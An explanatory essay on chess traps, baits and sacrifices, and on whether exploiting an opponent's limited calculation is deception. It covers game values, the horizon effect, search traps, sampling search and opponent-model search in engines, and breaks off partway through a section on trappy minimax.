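# Whether exploiting an opponent's limited computation counts as deception

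## Traps and sacrifices in games where nothing is hidden

In game theory, a game has perfect information if every player can see the whole state of the game and all the earlier moves. Chess, Go and checkers have perfect information. Poker does not, because each player holds hidden cards, and a bluff works by giving a false impression of them. Chess players have nothing comparable to misrepresent, but they still lead one another into mistakes all the time, and much of their vocabulary for doing so comes from trickery. They set traps, and they call it a swindle when a player escapes from a lost position by fooling the opponent. The word "gambit", for an opening that offers material, goes back to an Italian expression for tripping a person up.

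In a game where nothing is hidden, a player can steer toward a position that takes more working out than the opponent can manage. If the opponent then makes a mistake, it is not obvious whether the first player has literally deceived them or simply played better.

### What a position is worth

A move is a mistake only by some standard, and for games like chess the standard comes from the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo. In a 1913 paper, translated into English in Schwalbe and Walker's *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory* (1997), he showed that the value of any chess position can be defined objectively, without psychological notions such as the "perfect player". A position is winning for White exactly when there is a set of continuations that contains an answer to every reply open to Black and in which White always wins within some fixed number of moves. If there is no such set,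 but there is one in which White never loses, the position is a draw. Otherwise, Black can force a win.

The Hungarian logician László Kalmár later stated the result in the form now called Zermelo's theorem, which is that every position is a win for one player, a win for the other, or a position from which both can avoid losing. UCLA's chronology of game theory (2017) credits Kalmár with the first proof, because Zermelo's paper did not give one.

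The game value v(p) of a position p is the result it leads to if both sides play perfectly from there, scored as +1 for a White win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a Black win. In a game that always ends, one can compute it backwards from the final positions, whose values are fixed by the rules. At any other position, v(p) is the highest value White can reach in one move if White is to move, or the lowest value Black can reach in one move if Black is to move. Repeating this step eventually gives the value of the starting position. Textbooks often attribute this method to Zermelo, but Schwalbe and Walker show that he did not use it. A player using the corresponding method for choosing moves, called minimax, takes the move with the best result on the assumption that the opponent always gives the strongest reply.

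Zermelo wrote that the number of possible continuations puts a "practically insurmountable obstacle" in the way of an exact analysis. Claude Shannon, the American mathematician, later estimated that there are about 10^120 possible games of chess. Báo Mới's *Google DeepMind và OpenAI đối mặt thách thức giải mã cờ vua* compares that figure with the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Chess is still unsolved. Hindustan Times' *Black is OK. White has a problem*, a column written during the 2026 title match between Gukesh and Sindarov, reports that the great majority of games between engines, and of correspondence games in which people may consult engines, end in draws. This is good reason to suspect that the starting position is a draw, but it is far from a proof.

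Every chess player, human or machine, is a bounded player, meaning one with too little time, memory or skill to work out the game value. There are exceptions near the end of a game, when few pieces remain and the analysis is short.

Zermelo ended his paper by remarking that if anyone settled the value of the starting position exactly, chess would lose its character as a game. Checkers has since provided a partial test of that remark. In 2007 a team under Jonathan Schaeffer at the University of Alberta showed that checkers is a draw from its normal starting position, after nearly two decades of work and with databases of some 39 trillion endgame positions. My Modern Met's *Here's What a Perfect Game of Checkers Looks Like, According to Researchers* points out that people still win and lose at checkers because they make mistakes. Schaeffer's result is public, but a player at the board cannot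 recompute it or memorize the databases. A solution might ruin a game if players could use it, but its existence alone changes little.

A player who sees the whole board can still be wrong about who is winning. The rules and the position together determine the game value, much as axioms determine which theorems follow, and a person can know every axiom and still get a theorem wrong. Working out what follows from a position takes computation, and players differ greatly in how much of it they can do.

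### Légal's mate

Sometimes a player's calculation falls only a few moves short. Légal's mate, named after the eighteenth-century French player Sire de Légal, is one of the oldest examples. In chess notation, letters and numbers name the squares; K, Q, B and N stand for king, queen, bishop and knight; and a move with no capital letter is a pawn move. An "x" marks a capture, "+" a check and "#" checkmate, and three dots before a move mean it is Black's. A knight or a bishop is usually considered worth about three pawns, and a queen about nine.

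The game begins 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 d6 3.Bc4 Bg4 4.Nc3 g6. Black's bishop on g4 now pins the white knight on f3 to White's queen on d1, so if the knight moves, Black can take the queen. White moves it anyway, capturing a pawn with 5.Nxe5.

Suppose Black takes the queen with 5...Bxd1. White replies 6.Bxf7+. Black's king cannot capture the bishop, because the knight on e5 protects it, and the only legal move is 6...Ke7. Then 7.Nd5 is checkmate. Every piece that took part in the mate was visible on the board when Black decided to capture the queen. To see the mate coming, Black needed to look three half-moves past the capture, one of them forced.

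In the lesson *Legall's Mate and Pseudo-Sacrifice*, Black's best reply is to take the knight with 5...dxe5 instead of taking the queen. White then plays 6.Qxg4 and is a pawn ahead, having given up a knight for a bishop and a pawn.

5.Nxe5 is a trap, a move that tempts the opponent into a bad reply. It also counts as a sound sacrifice, a move that gives up material and is at least as good as any other against the strongest reply. Strictly, showing that it is sound requires comparing it with all of White's other options on move five, including the quiet h2–h3, which would attack the bishop on g4 and prompt Black to retreat it or exchange it for the knight. The line above shows only that White profits even if Black makes no mistake on the fifth move and so avoids the mate, but that is enough here.

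### The Blackburne Shilling Gambit

The other standard example reverses this. After 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bc4 (the Italian Game), Black plays 3...Nd4. The knight no longer guards the pawn on e5, so White appears to be able to take it for free.

If White takes the e5 pawn with 4.Nxe5, Black answers 4...Qg5, attacking both the knight on e5 and the pawn on g2. The tempting reply 5.Nxf7 attacks Black's queen and rook at once but loses quickly to 5...Qxg2 6.Rf1 Qxe4+ 7.Be2 Nf3#. White's own pieces block the king's escape, and the bishop on e2 cannot take the knight because it shields the king from the queen. White does better with 5.Bxf7+, which gives up a piece for two pawns and some attack but lets White play on.

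Torres (2010), in *1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bc4 Nd4*, annotates a game from Cologne in 1912 in which Borislav Kostić, playing Black, won with this idea in seven moves. Torres marks 4.Nxe5 as the mistake that Black is hoping for and lists four better moves: castling, 4.Nxd4, 4.c3 and even the modest 4.d3. On the size of White's advantage the annotators differ. Torres considers White to be winning after 4.Nxd4 exd4 5.c3 d5 6.exd5 Qe7+ 7.Kf1, while others give White only a slight edge in the same line. None of them recommends 3...Nd4 on its merits. (Legend has the English master Joseph Henry Blackburne winning shillings with it from café visitors. Torres says that he never played it, and adds that it is no gambit either, since White cannot take the pawn without losing material.)

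A trap like this is a bait, meaning a move that is worse than another available move against the strongest reply and so helps only if the opponent errs. Black had sensible alternatives on the third move, such as 3...Bc5 or 3...Nf6, but chose a move that does well only when White takes the pawn.

In practice White often goes wrong. Chessiverse's *Italian Game*, which draws on 233 million games from the chess server Lichess, reports that White wins 50.7% of games in this opening and Black 45.3%. Lichess' *Italian Game* reports that Black wins 49% and White 47% after 3...Nd4. Of Black's six most popular third moves, this is the only one after which Black wins more often than White. These percentages are consistent with a poor move scoring well against bounded players. They do not prove that the trap causes the wins, because they do not adjust for who plays the move or against whom, and they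 do not show how many of the defeated White players took the pawn on e5.

The difference between a sound sacrifice and a bait can depend on a single piece. If Black has a knight on c6 in Légal's position, 5.Nxe5 is a blunder, because Black can play 5...Nxe5 and the recapturing knight also protects the bishop on g4. White is then down a knight for a pawn. If Black takes the queen instead, the same mate follows. Taking the queen is equally tempting in both versions, and only the outcome of the correct reply differs. Chess historians suspect that Légal really played the version with the knight on c6, and that later writers rearranged the opening moves to remove the flaw.

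The word "worse" is hard to apply here, though, because a position's game value can only be a win, a draw or a loss, and nobody has computed it for the position after 3...Nd4. That position may well be a draw, and so may the one after 3...Bc5. If both are, a player who could calculate perfectly would have no reason to prefer either move. Annotators who call 3...Nd4 bad are using a finer scale, an estimate of how much easier the move makes White's game. The labels "sound" and "bait" depend on such estimates whenever the exact value can't be computed, which is the case for nearly all chess positions before the late endgame.

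With that finer scale, a player using minimax can choose 5.Nxe5 in Légal's line but will never choose 3...Nd4. To justify 3...Nd4, a player needs an opponent model, which is a prediction of what a particular opponent will play, including mistakes.

### Sham sacrifices and real ones

Chess players have an older way of classifying sacrifices, based on a different distinction. The Austrian master Rudolf Spielmann set it out in the 1930s in *The Art of Sacrifice in Chess*, now available in a revised edition (Spielmann, 2015). In a sham sacrifice, the player gives up material for a definable time and has foreseen the consequences from the start. A series of forced moves wins the material back with some advantage or ends in mate. Such a sacrifice involves no risk, and Spielmann thought it hardly counted as a sacrifice. He compared it to an advantageous business deal.

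One of his examples uses the Légal pattern. Black's bishop on g4 pins the white knight on f3 to the queen, as before, and Black has just used a knight to recapture a pawn on e5. White takes that knight with 7.Nxe5, again leaving the queen to be taken. If Black takes the queen, White mates in two moves; otherwise White is a piece ahead.

In a real sacrifice, the player cannot calculate the consequences accurately and has to rely on judgement. In the Muzio Gambit, for example, White castles after 1.e4 e5 2.f4 exf4 3.Nf3 g5 4.Bc4 g4 and lets Black take the knight on f3, in return for bringing the other pieces out faster. White does not know whether that will be enough to make up for the knight. Spielmann considered this risk the hallmark of a real sacrifice.

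A sacrifice's soundness depends on the position and the best reply, while Spielmann's distinction between real and sham sacrifices depends on how much the player making the sacrifice has worked out. A beginner who plays 5.Nxe5 in Légal's line on a hunch is making what Spielmann would call a real sacrifice, though the same move is a sham sacrifice for a master. A player who could compute the game value of every position would never make a real sacrifice.

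The Shilling Gambit does not fit well under either heading. Black can know every variation after 4.Nxe5 and still be gambling with 3...Nd4, because White may not take the pawn. A player of the Muzio is instead unsure about the position itself.

Real sacrifices can exploit the opponent's limits too. Keene (2013), in *Sacrificial rite*, reports that Spielmann thought the power of a sacrifice lay less in its soundness than in its capacity to daze and confuse. Spielmann's own opening chapter is more measured. He writes that the opponent, "tempted or forced" into useless moves, loses the coordination of the pieces, but he mostly describes sacrifices as a way to increase an existing advantage. On either account, the attacker may know the game value no better than the defender does, and may sincerely believe in an attack that a stronger player would refute.

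Both of the standing examples come with stories of play-acting that need setting aside. Légal is said to have touched his knight and drawn back his hand, as if he had only just noticed the pin, and then let his opponent hold him to the rule that a player must move a piece once touched. In the Shilling Gambit, Black is supposed to gasp "Oh my God" after 3...Nd4, as though the pawn had been left hanging by accident. The same moves can be played in silence, but play-acting gives a false sign of what the player is thinking, which the opponent cannot see, and so adds hidden information to a game that otherwise has none.

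Whether those moves deceive depends on whether deception requires a hidden fact, a false belief in the opponent, an intent to produce that belief, or only an effect that benefits one player at the other's expense. Légal's sacrifice and the Shilling Gambit both leave every piece in view, and both can leave the opponent with a false belief, but only the Shilling Gambit needs the opponent to act on it. Definitions based on different requirements may therefore classify the two cases differently.

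## How a move misleads a player who cannot search far enough

When Black takes the queen in Légal's line, Black has stopped calculating too early. Chess programs make the same kind of mistake, and one can trace a program's mistake through the numbers it computes.

A program cannot follow every line to the end of the game, so it searches only a limited number of half-moves ahead, called its search depth. At each position where it stops, an evaluation function assigns a score, usually in pawns, based on material and on smaller considerations such as king safety. Minimax then carries these scores back to the current position as though they were game values. Abramson (1985), in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, objects that this procedure "minimaxes estimated values" instead of estimating the minimax value, and the two can differ a great deal.

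Suppose White can capture a knight or make a quiet move. Black has two replies to each. White can then continue with X or Y, and Black again has two replies. The scores are in pawns, and a plus sign means White is ahead.

| White's move | Black's reply | Score after two half-moves | Scores after four, if White plays X | Scores after four, if White plays Y | Value of the reply at depth four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
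| Capture | Retreat | +3 | +3 or +5 | +2 or +4 | +3 |
| Capture | Pawn sacrifice | +4 | −5 or +4 | −6 or +6 | −5 |
| Quiet move | Advance | 0 | 0 or +1 | −1 or +2 | 0 |
| Quiet move | Exchange | +1 | +1 or +2 | 0 or +3 | +1 |

A search of two half-moves assumes that Black will pick the reply with the lower score. That gives +3 for the capture and 0 for the quiet move, so the program captures the knight.

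A search of four half-moves works back from the later scores. If Black answers the capture by sacrificing a pawn, White can play X or Y. After X, Black chooses the reply that scores −5 over the one that scores +4, and after Y, Black chooses −6 over +6. White therefore prefers X, which scores −5. Black will sacrifice, so the capture is worth −5 and the program makes the quiet move instead.

The shorter search also gets Black's reply wrong. After two half-moves, the sacrifice looks like the weaker reply because it gives up another pawn. The program cannot tell from the +3 alone that the score is unreliable, since a search to the end of the game could return the same score.

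Deeper search usually helps in chess, but not in every game. Abramson studied board splitting, a game invented by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which two players take turns cutting down a board of ones and zeros until one square is left. When the evaluation function only counted the ones, looking further ahead sometimes made a program play worse. Once the function also recognized certain forced wins, deeper search no longer made play worse. This fits Pearl's explanation that chess programs gain from depth because many lines end early, and each ending that a search reaches replaces an estimate with an exact value.

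### The horizon effect

Stopping a search in the middle of an exchange gives absurd scores, so chess programs go on examining captures at the cut-off until the position is calm. In *Chess as Problem Solving*, Berliner (1974) shows that this precaution can also create errors, and calls the problem the horizon effect.

In his best-known example, White's bishop stands on a4, and Black's pawns are about to trap it. ChessBase's *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* remarks that any human player can see the bishop is lost. A program that searches three half-moves ahead first tries retreating the bishop to b3, finds that Black's pawn advances to c4, and scores the bishop as lost. It then tries pushing a pawn to e5 to attack a knight. Black takes the pawn and the bishop retreats to b3, which uses up the three half-moves. The extra search at the cut-off never examines the advance to c4 because it is not a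 capture, so the program scores the bishop as saved and only a pawn as lost.

On the next move the bishop is still doomed, and the program gives up something else to delay the loss again. Berliner had seen programs do this for five or six moves in a row, going from well ahead to hopelessly behind. Searching two half-moves deeper would expose this threat, but the program would make the same mistake when faced with a slower one.

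Berliner also describes a positive form of the effect, in which a program takes a gain too early because its search doesn't reach the larger gain that waiting would bring. In one of his positions, White has a pawn close to promotion. White could force a new queen by making two bishop moves before advancing the pawn, but a program that searches only three half-moves ahead advances it at once, which lets Black give up a knight for it.

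Berliner says that the program "fools itself". Black doesn't have to do anything to make White's program evaluate the bishop as safe, so an evaluation can be false without anyone deceiving the program. But an opponent who knows roughly how far ahead the program searches can aim for positions whose refutations lie just beyond that depth.

### Search traps in grandmaster games

In *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010) tried to measure how common such opportunities are. They define a level-k search trap as a position, reached by a player's own move, in which the opponent can force a win within k half-moves. A full-width search, which examines every legal move at each step, avoids the trap if it looks k + 1 half-moves ahead. In Légal's line, White mates three half-moves after Black takes the queen, so taking the queen leads to a level-3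 trap, and a full-width search of four half-moves avoids it.

Each trap has a level because a lost position is dangerous only if the opponent can find the win. If the winning line is too deep for either player to find, moving into the position does no harm in practice. Whether a position is a trap therefore depends on how much both players can compute.

Researchers examined positions from 200 grandmaster games at half-moves 15, 31, 47 and 63, and checked whether the player to move had a legal move leading into a trap of level 1, 3 or 5. At half-move 47, about 12% of the positions offered one. In another 200 games, in which a program made about a third of its moves at random, the figure at the same point was as high as 15%. These percentages measure how often players could have fallen into a trap, not how often they did. They also don't show how many of the traps were tempting. A level-1 trap,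 for example, is a move that allows mate in one, which a grandmaster easily avoids.

Most mistakes in chess lose material or position rather than allowing a quick mate. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman, 2010) defines a soft trap for these cases as a position that a player's own move leads to, in which the opponent can improve their score on a chosen evaluation function by at least a fixed amount within k half-moves. At the end of the Shilling Gambit, for example, White can avoid mate on move seven by moving the queen to e2, but Black's knight then captures it.

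The team found at least one soft trap in 52% of 50 complete grandmaster games. They detected the traps by looking for positions where searches of two and eight half-moves disagreed significantly about the value of the best move. In one of these positions, Black is in check, and the shorter search moves the king to h8. This lets White trap a rook by pushing a pawn to f5. Black can delay the loss with a bishop check, much as the program did in Berliner's example, but still loses at least a rook. The longer search pushes a pawn to g6 instead, which prevents this. The 52% is not comparable to the 12% because it covers whole games and milder losses.

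Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, give another indication of how easily one mistake can change a chess game. They used the engine Stockfish 13 to score every move in large samples of positions. In 40–50% of the positions, more than nine in ten of the alternatives to the best move changed which side Stockfish scored as ahead. Part of this comes from nearly level positions, where a tiny change in the score can change which side is ahead.

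### Why sampling misses traps

Ramanujan and his colleagues were trying to explain why a method that had transformed computer Go did badly at chess. The method, UCT (Upper Confidence bounds applied to Trees), runs thousands of trial lines instead of examining every move to the same depth. At each position s in a trial, it picks the move a with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + c·√(log n(s) / n(s,a)).

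Here Q(s,a) is the average result of earlier trials that used the move, n(s) is the number of visits to the position, n(s,a) is the number of times the search has tried the move there, and c controls how strongly the search favors moves it has tried less often. On the opponent's turn, the search applies the same rule from the opponent's side. The original version of the program finishes each trial with random moves and averages the result into every position along the way.

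The averaging can hide a trap. Suppose that one of Black's 30 replies to White's move forces mate and the other 29 lead to roughly even play. At first the mating reply also looks even, because it works only with the right follow-up, which random play rarely includes. The average for White's move therefore stays near zero. Minimax scores White's move as a loss as soon as the search reaches the mate, however many of the other replies are harmless.

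Ramanujan and colleagues tested this on one board for each trap level, scoring a certain loss as −1. On the level-5 board, UCT rated the trap move −0.066 and its own first choice −0.056. On the level-7 board, the values were +0.004 and +0.011. The team then started UCT at the trap itself and let it visit ten times as many positions as minimax had needed. The value fell to −1 at level 3 but stayed above −0.15 at levels 5 and 7, although some level-7 runs found the win. With the level-7 trap, UCT spent nearly 95% of its time more than seven half-moves deep, past the mate it was missing, so a player can look further ahead than an opponent and still miss a closer threat.

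Better evaluation did not solve this problem. In their paper on soft traps, Ramanujan and colleagues replaced UCT's random playouts with the evaluation function of the program GNU Chess. Even with 50,000 trials per move, UCT played only about as well as a minimax search two half-moves deep.

Some of the top chess engines now use a modified form of sampling search. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026) distinguishes two main kinds of engine. Stockfish and related engines use minimax and now evaluate positions with a neural network. AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero combine sampling with a network trained on games the program plays against itself. This network scores positions in place of random playouts and ranks the moves to try first, so the search may reach a critical reply early.

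Leela with search competes with Stockfish for the title of strongest chess engine, according to *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Leela had a tournament rating of 2292 when its network chose moves without search and 2858 when it searched with 400 trials per move. With that difference in rating, the stronger player should score about 96%.

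Some of the old weakness remains. Czech, Korus and Kersting (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero*, report that an AlphaZero-style search can miss a critical move, or take impractically long to return to a good move that looked poor on its first visits. They added a component that marks proven wins and losses, so that averaging no longer hides them, and made the search occasionally explore at random. These and several other changes gained about 69 rating points in chess. Sampling programs without Leela's training still do badly against deep minimax. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), newly built sampling programs scored 0% against a mid-strength version of Stockfish. None of these papers repeats the 2010 trap tests, so it remains unclear how often Leela misses a level-5 or level-7 trap.

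### Finding a trap by changing the depth

A trap move looks good to a shallow search and bad to a deep one, so comparing an engine's scores at different depths can reveal it. Biswas and Regan, in *Quantifying Depth and Complexity of Thinking and Knowledge*, turn this into a formula. Let δ_d(m) be the amount, suitably scaled, by which move m falls short of the best move at depth d, and let D be the greatest depth searched. The swing of the move is the sum

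sw(m) = Σ [δ_d(m) − δ_D(m)], for d = 1 to D.

A move's swing is negative if the move looks better at low search depths than it turns out to be. Biswas and Regan describe such a move as intuitively a trap. The swing is positive if the move's value emerges only at greater depths, as with many sound sacrifices.

A famous example comes from the 2008 world championship match between Viswanathan Anand and Vladimir Kramnik. Kramnik, playing White, captured a pawn with 29.Nxd4. Black's queen can take the knight, but after 29...Qxd4 30.Rd1 the rook attacks the queen and the black knight behind it on the same file. The likely continuation is 30...Nf6 31.Rxd4 Nxg4 32.Rd7+ Kf6 33.Rxb7 Rc1+ 34.Bf1, which leaves White a pawn ahead. But Black then has 34...Ne3. If White takes the knight with 35.fxe3, Black recaptures with 35...fxe3, and White cannot stop the pawn on e3. Kramnik had missed the knight move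 and resigned when Anand played it.

In *Depth of Satisficing*, Regan (2015) ran the position through Stockfish 6, which scored 29.Nxd4 as good for White from depth 9 to depth 14 and scored it as a mistake at depth 15. In the forum thread *Kramnik blunder position*, begun by Singleton, users posted output from several engines of the time, and the results differed widely. HIARCS 12 scored the capture at +0.68 at depth 10 and −2.11 at depth 11, while Fritz 10 still scored it at +1.69 at depth 16 and took about twenty minutes to reach −2.13 at depth 18. Stated depths are not directly comparable across engines because engines extend some lines and cut others short, so the same nominal depth can cover quite different moves.

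Comparing an engine's shallow and deep searches can miss a trap. *Finding Traps with Stockfish* describes a game between A. Petrosian and Hazai in which Black, in a bad position, offered the queen with 45...Qb6. White took it, and Black's pawns then sealed the board so that White could not break through. Stockfish still scored the position as a win for White at every depth, so the comparison revealed no trap. The article also notes that a trap works only if it tempts the opponent, and a move that a shallow search rates highly may not tempt a person.

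### How people miss moves

Human error is not just shallow search, so reducing an engine's search depth does not accurately imitate a weak player. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) counted how often versions of Stockfish limited to depths from 1 to 15 chose the move a human had played. Depth 1 matched human moves more often than depth 5, and depth 15 matched them most often. An engine can thus lose about as often as a weak player while making different mistakes. Reproducing the human mistakes requires a model trained on human games.

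A full-width search examines every legal move up to its depth limit, whereas people consider only a few and tend to overlook certain kinds. Chess teachers often warn about backward moves and about quiet moves in the middle of a series of captures. Légal's mate begins with a move by a pinned knight, which many players dismiss because they have learned that a pinned piece cannot move. Anand's 34...Ne3 is a quiet move at the end of a line full of captures and checks. Kramnik seems to have seen the eleven half-moves before it but missed 34...Ne3 itself.

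People can also see very far ahead when a line has few branches. Berliner gives a queen sacrifice that leads to mate in 19 half-moves, which a former world champion played against one of 20 simultaneous opponents. Nearly every move in the line is a check, so a player has little to keep track of. Berliner believed that 99% of masters would find the sacrifice, although the programs of 1974, which searched about five half-moves ahead, could not.

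Another difference is that people stop searching once they are satisfied. Salant and Spenkuch (2025) model a player who accepts a good enough move instead of comparing all of them, and who misjudges complicated moves more than simple ones. Data on hundreds of millions of moves by experienced players fit this model better than one in which players look for the best move. Kramnik may have stopped because the capture kept looking good, as it did in the engine's scores over a long range of depths. Regan reports his colleague Biswas's view that such a plateau discourages further search.

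Depth still predicts much of what people miss. In Biswas and Regan's data, players rated around 2700, close to the world's best, found the engine's best move about 72% of the time when its swing was small and 29% when its swing was largest. For players rated around 2200, the figures were 62% and 21%. High-swing moves are good moves whose value appears only in deeper search, so these figures measure missed opportunities more than traps. Regan also reports that engines need to search deeper to expose the mistakes of higher-rated players, so a trap for a strong player generally needs a deeper refutation than a trap for a beginner.

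The position can affect how often a player errs more than the player's rating does. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) studied chess endgames whose exact values are known. According to Pacific Standard's *Why Do People Make Mistakes in Chess (or Medicine or Driving)?*, one additional losing option among five moves affected the error rate about as much as 600 rating points. A player choosing between equally good moves can therefore make an opponent's mistake more likely, since one of those moves may leave the opponent with a much harder problem.

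That difficulty is hard to measure in advance. Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, estimates the chance of finding the best move as 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/Δ₀)), where Δ is its lead over the second-best move and Δ₀ depends on the player's skill. The larger the lead, the higher the estimated chance. The move 34...Ne3 was better than any alternative by more than three pawns, so even with Barthelemy's setting for beginners, the formula gives at least a 95% chance of finding it, yet a former world champion did not see it coming. The lead measures how much is at stake but leaves out whether people tend to look for that kind of move.

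Kramnik saw the whole board and knew the rules. As far as anyone can tell, he also got the first eleven half-moves of the line right, but his own calculation led him to misjudge the value of the position after 34.Bf1. Anand's earlier moves had helped bring about a position in which that mistake was damaging, but none of them gave Kramnik a false observation.

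## Whether the engine is counting on a mistake

Anand's moves do not show whether he chose any of them because he expected Kramnik to miscalculate. The question has a clearer meaning for a chess engine, since we can check whether the opponent's likely mistakes affect how the program scores a move. Leaving aside what philosophers mean by intention, we can say that an engine counts on a mistake if its choice of move depends on the chance that the opponent will not play the strongest reply.

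A minimax engine does not count on a mistake, because it scores each move against the strongest reply. The opponent may well make a mistake after one of the engine's sacrifices, but that possibility does not raise the move's score.

An engine with an opponent model can choose a move because of an expected mistake. Suppose move A leads to a score of 0 whatever the opponent replies, while move B leads to −1 after the right reply and +5 after the wrong one. Minimax scores B at −1 and plays A. If the opponent goes wrong with probability p, B earns on average

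−1·(1 − p) + 5p = 6p − 1,

which is more than 0 once p exceeds 1/6. An engine that expects this opponent to err one time in four will play B. In general, if a move costs c against the right reply and gains g after the wrong one, both measured against the safe alternative, it pays when p is greater than c/(c + g).

### Following the predicted reply

Two research groups worked out a search method for this in 1993: Carmel and Markovitch in Haifa, and Iida, Uiterwijk and van den Herik in Maastricht. Donkers (2003), in *Nosce Hostem*, a doctoral thesis on the method, gives the rule for what both groups' work amounts to, opponent-model search. The engine has its own evaluation function V₀ and attributes another one, V_op, to the opponent. It then scores a position h as follows:

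- At its own turns, v₀(h) is the highest v₀ it can reach in one move.
- At the opponent's turns, v₀(h) is the v₀ of the position after the predicted reply, which is the reply an ordinary minimax search with V_op would choose.
- Where the search stops, v₀(h) = V₀(h).

If the opponent model rates two replies equally, the engine assumes the opponent will choose the one that is worse for the engine. *Incorporating Opponent Models into Adversary Search* (Carmel and Markovitch, 1996) generalized the method so that the modelled opponent can have its own model of the engine. Minimax is the special case in which the opponent evaluates positions exactly as the engine does and wants the opposite result.

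The earlier example shows how the rule works. A search of four half-moves scored the capture at +3 if Black retreats and −5 if Black sacrifices a pawn, and it scored the quiet move at 0. Suppose White's engine searches that far but models Black as comparing only the scores right after the reply, which were +3 for the retreat and +4 for the sacrifice. Black wants a low score, so the engine predicts the retreat, scores the capture at +3 and plays it.

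The program that searched only two half-moves also captured the knight, because its search did not reach the danger. The opponent-model engine found the danger and captured anyway. Both made the same move, so an observer would have to look at their calculations to tell them apart.

Iida and his colleagues defined the risk of such a choice as the difference between the score minimax guarantees and the score the engine gets if the opponent answers correctly. Here that is 0 − (−5) = 5. The possible gain is the difference between the predicted score and the minimax score, here 3. The capture therefore has a better expected score than the minimax move only if Black answers incorrectly more than 5/8 of the time.

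Minimax also predicts a reply, but if its scores are right, any other reply leaves the engine at least as well off as the predicted one. In opponent-model search, a reply the model didn't predict can leave the engine worse off than its score indicated.

Donkers points out that the engine can also go wrong by misjudging the position rather than the opponent. Overrating a single position usually does a minimax engine little harm, because its search assumes the opponent will avoid that position. An engine that models its opponent may instead predict that the opponent will move into that position, and it then steers toward whatever it overrates most. In one of Donkers's examples, the engine expects a score of 9 but gets 2 from a starting position worth 6.

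This may help explain why the method has worked less well in practice than in theory. In one set of Othello experiments, engines that modelled a shallower opponent did up to 4 percent better than minimax, but they had the opponent's exact evaluation function. Donkers ran experiments in several games, found the results in a chess endgame unconvincing, and concluded that the method was less widely applicable than people had expected.

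### Comparing the two values

The example with A and B suggests a general test. For a move m, let v(m, r) be the score after the reply r, and let q(r | m) be the probability that the opponent model gives to that reply. Then

W(m) = the lowest v(m, r) over all replies r

is the move's value against perfect play, and

E(m) = Σ q(r | m)·v(m, r)

is its expected value against the modelled opponent. E(m) is never lower than W(m), and the difference between them is what the opponent's expected mistakes add.

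If an engine picks the move with the highest W, the choice is justified even if the opponent plays perfectly, however large E is. If it picks a move with a lower W and a higher E instead, only the opponent's expected mistakes can justify the choice.

W alone can justify 5.Nxe5 in Légal's line, but a case for 3...Nd4 in the Shilling Gambit has to rest on E. Suppose, for illustration, that after 3...Nd4 Black gains two pawns if White takes on e5 and loses half a pawn otherwise. The gambit is then worthwhile only if White takes the pawn more than one time in five.

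Someone who sees only the moves can use this comparison as evidence about the engine. Someone with access to the program can test the engine more directly by putting all the probability in q on the strongest reply, changing nothing else, and checking whether the engine still has a reason to make the same move. An engine that plays 5.Nxe5 might pass or fail this test, depending on what else it could have played and how it weighed the options.

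### Traps that cost nothing

With exact game values, the comparison can be a tie. Suppose A is a certain draw. If B loses against the right reply and wins against the wrong one, B is better only if the opponent errs more than half the time. But if B draws against the right reply instead of losing, c is zero and any chance of a mistake makes B better. The two moves then have the same minimax value, so an engine that breaks ties by E will always play B without giving anything up.

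The same thing happens in lost positions, as a small game in Donkers shows. Two players take turns removing one, two or three matches from a pile of five, and whoever takes the last match wins. The first player wins by taking one match, because the second player must then leave one, two or three, and the first player can take them all. All three of the second player's moves lose against perfect play, so minimax cannot choose among them. But if the second player knows that the first player never takes three matches, the only winning move is to take one. That leaves three matches, the first player removes one or two, and the second player takes the rest.

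In the early 1990s the computer scientist Peter Jansen turned this idea into a rule for solved chess endgames. Among moves with the same value, the engine chooses the one that leaves the opponent the smallest share of correct replies. If two moves both hold the draw, but the first leaves one correct reply out of five and the second leaves four out of five, the engine plays the first. Jansen assumed that people err more often when fewer of their possible replies are correct, and the endgame study described earlier supports that assumption.

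Donkers remarks that this rule strictly involves no speculation, since the engine still plays optimally. The engine takes no risk by following the rule, but it chooses one optimal move over another because the opponent may go wrong. An engine can therefore count on a mistake without playing a bait.

A finer scale can sometimes restore the difference in score between a trap and the best move. Endgame databases often record how many moves a win takes, so an engine can score a win as 1,000 minus the number of moves and a loss as −1,000 plus that number. If a losing player sets a trap that allows a quicker mate, the trap then scores lower than the move that holds out longest, although both lose.

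In most positions, though, engines can only estimate the advantage in pawns. Press and Golubev (2026) note in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* that, by a formula used on Lichess, an advantage of 0.75 to 1.25 pawns corresponds to a winning chance of roughly 57–61%. Between perfect players, the result of any position would already be settled, so these percentages describe players who make mistakes.

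The choice of scale also affects the threshold. By the same formula, being one pawn down gives a winning chance of about 41%, and being five pawns up gives about 86%. If the scores in the example with A and B are in pawns, B gives the better average winning chance only when the opponent errs more than about 20% of the time, rather than 1/6 of the time. Against an opponent whose error rate is between those two thresholds, an engine that averaged pawn scores would play B, and one that averaged winning chances would play A.

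### Predicting the mistake

Opponent-model search requires an estimate of how the opponent evaluates positions. Trappy minimax, which Gordon and Reda introduced in 2006, gets this estimate from the engine's own shallow searches. Engines commonly search to depth one, then depth two and so on, and base the move on the deepest result. Trappy minimax also keeps the shallower scores and, like the swing measure described earlier, uses them to find replies that look better than they are.

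Fang, Chi and Jian, in *A Trappy Alpha-Beta Search Algorithm in Chinese Chess Computer Game*, retell Gordon and Reda's example. The engine considers a move that guarantees it a score of at least 6 if the opponent finds the best reply. Another reply looks very appealing to the opponent at depths three to nine, but at depth ten it turns out to be considerably worse than the correct one. The engine raises the move's score to reflect this opportunity:

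adjusted score = W(m) + scaled value of (trappiness × profit).

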